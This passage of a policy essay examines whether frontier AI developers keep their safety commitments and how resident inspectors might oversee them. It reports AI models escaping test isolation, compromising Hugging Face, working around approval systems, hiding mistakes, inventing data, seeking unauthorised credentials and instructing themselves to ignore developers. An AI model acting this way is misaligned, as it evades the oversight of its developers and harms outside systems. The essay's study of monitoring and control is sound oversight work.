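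Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new safety tests after a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode, that scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by the existing evaluations. The company later added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

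xAI had given itself an unusually precise rule: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. In Gujarat, a cluster of pollution readings just under the limit helped to expose false reports, but a single score just under the limit proves nothing, since xAI may have trained the model until it passed.

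Gallagher's account is partisan and gives the companies' replies only briefly, but the facts of the OpenAI and xAI cases are largely undisputed. The disagreement is over what the rules mean. In each case, the company chose the interpretation that allowed the release, and no outside body could decide the question beforehand. University researchers can't choose their own interpretation of a review board's conditions, because the board decides what those conditions require.

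### Attempts to score compliance

Few studies measure whether companies keep their own promises. METR compared the wording of twelve safety policies. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. METR did not check whether any company had met its conditions. Its comparison used the version of Anthropic's policy from before the February rewrite.

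In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against eight promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. On securing models against theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept its models safe but published nothing about it would also score zero, so the figures measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The promises were also separate from the companies' own safety frameworks.

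For the better-known AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies on their safety practices in general, so a company can earn a poor grade while keeping every promise it has made. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, the highest grade that year.

Anthropic has published one review of its own compliance. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test without updating the policy, left some standard techniques out of its testing, and designed one set of tests without building in the safety margin it had promised. It judged the risk minimal in every case. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushing made the tests worse, and dropped the fixed safety margin, because nobody could yet estimate one with confidence.

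Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, and its explanations are plausible. Still, two of the remedies relaxed the rule Anthropic had failed to meet. A company that reviews itself can always do this, and outsiders have trouble telling whether a rule was bad or merely inconvenient. Anthropic now also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Like the Illinois audit, that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

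### Models that escaped their test environments

OpenAI disclosed the most serious incident in July 2026. It had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. That month, OpenAI also said it had paused internal use of another new model after incidents in which the model worked around the company's approval system.

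Anthropic then found incidents of its own. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in July and August. In three cases, models had reached real external systems because an outside testing partner had set up the isolation incorrectly. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has disclosed similar incidents.

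Events this rare are hard for outsiders to find. If each of the three incidents occupied one record, an outsider who read 1,000 of the 141,000 records at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic deserves credit for searching all the records and warning the victims. But it did the search after the fact, and no effective alarm had gone off when the models reached the outside systems.

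On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents. Its models had variously hidden mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and put files on public websites. One unreleased model had left itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the disclosure. Fried and Sabin do not report when OpenAI itself noticed, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure.

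OpenAI also set itself deadlines for disclosing future incidents, with six business days for straightforward cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving third parties, will take longer, and these are likely to include the most serious incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at the company, told Axios that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard. He blamed the incidents partly on models improving faster than expected and partly on the lack of controls that OpenAI could have had in place. Many security experts put more weight on the missing controls and think basic ones would have prevented many of these incidents.

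### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework twice led, directly or indirectly, to a halt. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first training pause for safety reasons. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company said it was not reacting specifically to the Hugging Face incident.

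On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the finding. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is the clearest known case of a developer applying a burdensome threshold to its most valuable model. It also shows that developers can resist the pressure Karnofsky describes to deny dangerous abilities, though after July OpenAI would have struggled to argue that its models were poor at hacking.

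Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its existing safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the company needs during development. A company that accepts such an increase is doing more than cosmetic compliance, whatever its motive.

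The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's automated monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers within another three, according to 北京商报. OpenAI permanently stopped the run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. It told the public on 25 September and resumed the paused work on 1 October.

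IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did detect the access. The kill switch then seems to have failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

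OpenAI changed its controls within weeks. In late September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a full *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use, is still an aspiration. In October the company announced the end of live internet access in frontier training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

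OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the whole arrangement. OpenAI contains models during research, monitors them closely when staff start to use them, and adds protection against misuse when customers do. A model must pass a review before each move to wider use. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down. This directly addresses the weakness of September, but a person or a monitor must still decide to use the system, and the people with that authority work for OpenAI.

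### What the public record can't settle

| Problem | Most telling evidence so far | What outsiders would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Executives have the last word at OpenAI and share it with one officer at Anthropic; disputed rules were read in favour of release | Releases that safety staff opposed, and what executives then did |
| Drift | Anthropic replaced a research threshold soon after struggling to rule it out | The same model judged under the old and new thresholds |
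| Quality of enforcement | OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape in minutes; Anthropic found three escapes only by searching old records | The dates on which companies discovered each incident, and an estimate of how many they missed |

The evidence is thinnest on capture. Under Anthropic's policy, internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the board and the Trust, but the company does not have to publish it. The public documents could look much the same whether safety staff had opposed every release in 2026 or none. OpenAI's two pauses are evidence that its executives do not always put speed first, but they don't show how the executives treat advice that never becomes public.

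The number of missed incidents is easier to estimate, at least in principle. In a hypothetical example, a developer's monitors find 20 incidents in a set of records, and an independent team searching the same records finds 10, of which the monitors had also found 5. The monitors caught half of what the second team found. If the two searches are independent, the monitors probably caught about half of all incidents, so the total is around 40. This total would be too low if both searches tended to miss the same well-hidden incidents, which is a serious worry with models that conceal their mistakes.

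A second search requires letting outsiders see the records. In November, OpenAI named four groups of outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" the company's chief executive had promised.

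## Proposals to inspect AI developers, tested against the evidence

A METR team working inside Anthropic is the closest thing to a resident inspector at an AI developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised the arrangement in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators with lasting, employee-like access to check whether the company kept its safety commitments and to report incidents, and he cited the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Neither company's evaluators have state authority, but their first months show what an inspector could learn and how much a developer might withhold.

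### METR at Anthropic, four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic invites outside evaluators because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that evaluators read this material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

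OpenAI divided the work among four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its team is six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation.

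The fourth, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even so, an evaluator has an obvious reason to please a client that might buy it.

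The terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI are the easiest to compare.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each embedded staff member |
| How long does the work last? | Eleven weeks for the first assessment; Amodei promised ongoing access | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
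| What can the evaluator see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who pays? | Anthropic pays no fee but supplies free use of its models | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What can the developer redact? | Narrow categories agreed in advance, under the October terms | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
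| Who controls publication? | METR, without an Anthropic veto | Transluce, but it may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator stop anything? | No | No |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know what Transluce could not examine. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

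The rules on talking to employees are tighter. According to NPR, if someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. At TD Bank, a list of approved contacts would probably have left out most of the branch staff who noticed the laundering.

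These terms are still an improvement on OpenAI's previous ones. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced contract clauses that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing and to keep the contract's terms confidential. Transluce has now published its terms, and Apollo says OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

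### A threshold of two

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a useful test of what inside access adds. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling of the pace of progress is one of the criteria in Anthropic's policy for whether a model has crossed the policy's research threshold.

The private version of the same Risk Report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),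 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold.

An outsider with only the public document could not have known how close the call was. A small team was enough to find out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

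The public still can't check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. The assessment began in August, so older terms may have applied. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

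Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, then asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company declined to give his committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

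Bank examination reports are also secret, but a public authority writes them and can act on them. Here a private company decides what the public and a parliament may read. In the deterrence formula, METR raised the chance of detection considerably and the chance of reporting somewhat. It did not change the chance of a sanction, because Anthropic alone decides what happens if one of its models has crossed the threshold.

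### What the proposals would let an inspector order

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals in June 2026 for laws that would require outside testing. OpenAI's blueprint would make federal evaluation mandatory but would not let the evaluators block a release, while under Anthropic's framework a release could be blocked over a bad result.

The federal evaluator OpenAI favors would have no veto, so it couldn't become a bottleneck, and a hostile government couldn't use it to shut a company down. Developers may also share more with an official who cannot punish them for it. But honest audits in Gujarat changed little at plants that faced no serious penalty. A federal evaluator whose warnings have no consequences would probably give the public better information about dangerous releases without preventing many of them.

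Inspectors with the power to block releases will sometimes block harmless ones. Suppose developers propose 40 releases a year and two of them are dangerous (these numbers are invented). If inspectors recognise three quarters of the dangerous models and wrongly hold a tenth of the harmless ones, they will on average stop 1.5 dangerous releases and delay 3.8 harmless ones. If a hold lapses after three weeks unless the agency gives written grounds for extending it, the wrongful delays add up to about eleven weeks a year across the industry. That seems tolerable if inspectors really are stopping dangerous releases, but not if they are mostly guessing.

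The law would also have to specify whether a model is approved or refused if inspectors miss their deadline. If it is approved, an understaffed agency will let most models through, which tempts developers to lobby for a small inspectorate. If it is refused, the same agency will block most models, which gives developers a reason to want a competent inspectorate.

An inspector who could only block releases would have had no authority to intervene in the worst events of 2026, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and OpenAI's September escape happened during training.

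*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, addresses this more directly by proposing examiners inside the companies. It is the closest of these proposals to how regulators supervise large banks and nuclear plants, and to Wills's case for supervision. Members of Congress are working on their own versions, including Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act that Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have outlined.

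Two other designs would keep the inspectors outside the government. In one, the state assigns private auditors to developers and pays them from a common pool, as in Gujarat. In the other, the industry pays for its own supervised body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that examines American brokerage firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

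| Design | Who picks the inspector? | Who pays? | What could the inspector order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators whom the developer invites | The developer | Often the evaluator's own funders | Nothing |
| Auditors whom the state assigns | The state, perhaps by lottery | Developers, through a common pool | Nothing directly; a regulator would act on the report |
| A supervised industry body | The body, under a public regulator | Its members | Fines, suspension or expulsion, subject to appeal |
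| State examiners in residence | The state | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | Whatever the law allows, including a pause |

A body modeled on FINRA could offer salaries closer to the industry's and write technical rules faster than a legislature. FINRA works partly because it has thousands of members, so no single firm supplies much of its budget. A body with five members would find it very hard to expel one that paid a third of its costs. Without sanctions, it would probably achieve as little as Responsible Care did in the chemical industry. For frontier AI, such a body might be most useful for pooling incident reports and testing methods, while someone else enforces the rules.

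### An inspection inside a frontier developer

A resident inspector at a frontier developer would have to follow a model through every stage of its life, because different things can go wrong at each one. The sketch below draws on how inspectors work in banks, drug plants and nuclear power stations.

| Stage | What the inspector reads | What the inspector runs | What the inspector asks |
|---|---|---|---|
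| Training | The safety argument for the run, network logs and alarms | A harmless program that tries to reach the live internet from the training environment | Engineers on shift: which alarms have you switched off, and why? |
| Internal use | The permissions staff have given the model, and a sample of records of what it did | Planted examples of misbehaviour, to see whether the monitors catch them | Ordinary users: what has it done that you did not expect? |
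| Release | Test results, internal objections and the framework in force when testing began | A random share of the reported tests, on the exact model for sale | Safety staff, in private: did you advise a delay? |

During training, the inspector's main job is to find the assumptions the company's safety argument depends on and try to show that they are false. At OpenAI in September, simply trying to reach the live internet might have exposed the gap before an agent found it. This kind of testing requires ordinary security skills, not a theory of how AI systems think.

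When a company uses its models internally, the inspector needs to measure how well the company's monitors detect misbehaviour. If the inspector plants 20 examples of misbehaviour and the monitors catch 18, the estimated detection rate is 90 percent, though with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Braithwaite's quality manager tested his laboratory in much the same way. The examples must resemble what real models do, and somebody will have to keep inventing new ones because staff may learn to recognise the old ones.

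Before a release, the inspector would rerun some of the company's tests. Suppose a developer reports 200 results and has invented or selectively reported 10 of them. An inspector who repeats 20 at random has about a two in three chance of picking at least one of those 10. The inspector should also check that the tested model is the one going on sale, which would have settled the dispute over Google's Deep Think. If the company has changed a threshold in the past year, the inspector can ask for the model's result under both the old and new thresholds.

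Only insiders can do some of this work. OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape within minutes, which an official reading the previous week's logs could not have done. The company's engineers also have to design the first tests for an ability that no earlier model had. Insiders also have to run very large experiments. For the release of an open model in 2025, OpenAI retrained copies to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the big laboratories had the infrastructure. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, so reviewing the method can be useful even when outsiders cannot replicate the result.

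An inspector should therefore spend much of the week with the company's own safety staff, who will know which tests are weak and which executives ignored them. A regular private meeting with the head of safety, which the chief executive can neither attend nor cancel, would cost almost nothing and would let the head of safety pass on a warning without becoming a whistleblower.

### Choosing, surprising and replacing inspectors

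METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had, but not all of it. The reform in Gujarat also stopped plants from choosing their auditors and had a second team repeat the measurements. Anthropic chose METR, and nobody with equal access repeats METR's work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

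Gyges was writing in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. A fully captured evaluator would be very unlikely to have published that disagreement. But the criticism is right about authority. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has reason to think about the next assessment when it writes up the current one, whether or not the developer pays it. A law could fix this fairly cheaply by having the state assign the evaluator, guarantee its access for a set term and pay a second team to repeat some of its work.

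Inspectors can less easily surprise a company in a six-week project with an agreed start date, approved staff and tests that the company has selected. The FDA's experience in India suggests that inspectors who give such notice can miss a good deal. A resident inspector is already in the building, so they don't need to arrive unannounced, but they do need the right to open any log or sit in on any meeting without first filing a request that gives the company time to prepare. METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to this than the OpenAI pilots do.

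The pilots are also short. Compliance in drug plants declines between inspections, and AI developers change their models and procedures far more often than drug makers do. A good report from Transluce in early 2027 will be little evidence of how well the developer tests its models that summer. This favours keeping inspectors on site permanently, which again raises the risk that they become too familiar with the company.

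A team can reduce both problems by changing its members in stages. If a resident team of six replaces two people every six months, nobody stays longer than 18 months and four people always know the company. Those who leave could join the resident team at another developer. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can already compare how the two companies handle the same problem, as bank examiners do across a group of banks. It would have to keep each company's secrets from the other.

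Inspection achieves little if the response takes too long. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it was assessing. Silicon Valley Bank failed while officials were still circulating a draft agreement. An AI inspectorate would need a short list of conditions, such as an unexplained escape or a disabled monitor, under which the senior inspector on site could order a pause that day. The company could appeal afterwards.

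For slower problems, the cap on TD Bank's assets is a better model than a fine. A regulator could limit the computing power a developer may use for new training runs until it repairs its controls. The developer would lose money each week it delayed the repair, and the regulator would not have to prove in court how much the breach was worth.

### The case against sending in the state

People who can test a frontier model are scarce, and the companies pay them far more than a government would. But a government would need only 30 people to place six at each of five developers, or perhaps 60 with specialists and a head office. METR reached a useful conclusion with fewer than three full-time staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. Recruiting 60 people is feasible if the state exempts them from ordinary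 pay scales. Keeping them may be harder than recruiting them, as it has been for the FDA, even though AI companies do not compete for its investigators.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper difficulty than pay. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra fears that it is therefore premature to talk of auditing and verifying. Even a state that hired the best people available could end up certifying models without knowing whether they are safe.

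Cotra's concern is a strong argument against officially certifying models as safe, but a weaker one against inspection. Inspectors can establish whether a network was isolated, whether monitors caught the planted examples and whether the company tested the model it released, all without waiting for a science of loss of control. Her concern is also a reason to object to the secrecy around METR's assessment, because a field can't develop good methods if most of the evidence stays redacted.

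Each inspecting organisation would hold valuable secrets, giving thieves another target. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, somebody systematically probed its infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

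The usual way to protect a developer's secrets is to have inspectors work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, and take away only their conclusions. This protects the model's weights well enough, but it does less to protect what inspectors remember, such as a new training method that a rival would pay for. Inspectors would therefore need to face criminal penalties for disclosure and a waiting period before joining another developer. Companies can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. A statute could give a few cleared legislators or judges the right to read what the company redacts, so that a refusal like the one Byrne received would not be final.

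Companies' strongest objection to inspection is the delay. If a review takes three months and a rival releases a model in the meantime, the inspected company may lose its lead for nothing. But most of that delay occurs because inspectors start only after the company has finished. Resident inspectors who have watched the training run already know most of what they need. OpenAI now requires its own review before a model moves to wider use, and an inspector could sit in on that review and raise objections there. A dispute would still cause delay, as it should. International competition is a harder problem because one country's inspectors can't slow another country's developers, which is a reason to keep holds short and rare.

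Because there are only a handful of developers, inspectors will also keep meeting the same people, many of whom they may have studied or worked with. Staged replacement has limited effect when there are only five companies to move between. Banning inspectors from taking jobs with developers also helps, though a long ban will deter the recruits the state most needs. It may be better to accept that resident inspectors will become somewhat friendly with staff, and to occasionally send a second team, chosen by lot from universities or foreign institutes, to repeat part of their work. Friendliness can also be useful, as the mine inspectors Braithwaite studied found.

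Political misuse is the most serious objection, and a current dispute makes it easy to imagine. Anthropic asked the American government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

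A government in such a quarrel could do a great deal of damage with a resident inspector. It could hold up one company's release while approving a rival's, or negotiate a contract using what its inspectors had read. The normal protections are written reasons for every order, a fast appeal to a court and an agency head whom the president cannot easily dismiss. The two rulings suggest that courts are an uncertain protection once the government invokes national security.

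The inspectorate's place in government therefore matters as much as its powers. A defence ministry that buys AI and wants fewer restrictions on its use should not also decide which companies are safe. Assigning auditors by lottery from an approved panel helps here, because neither the developer nor an angry official can choose who reads the logs.
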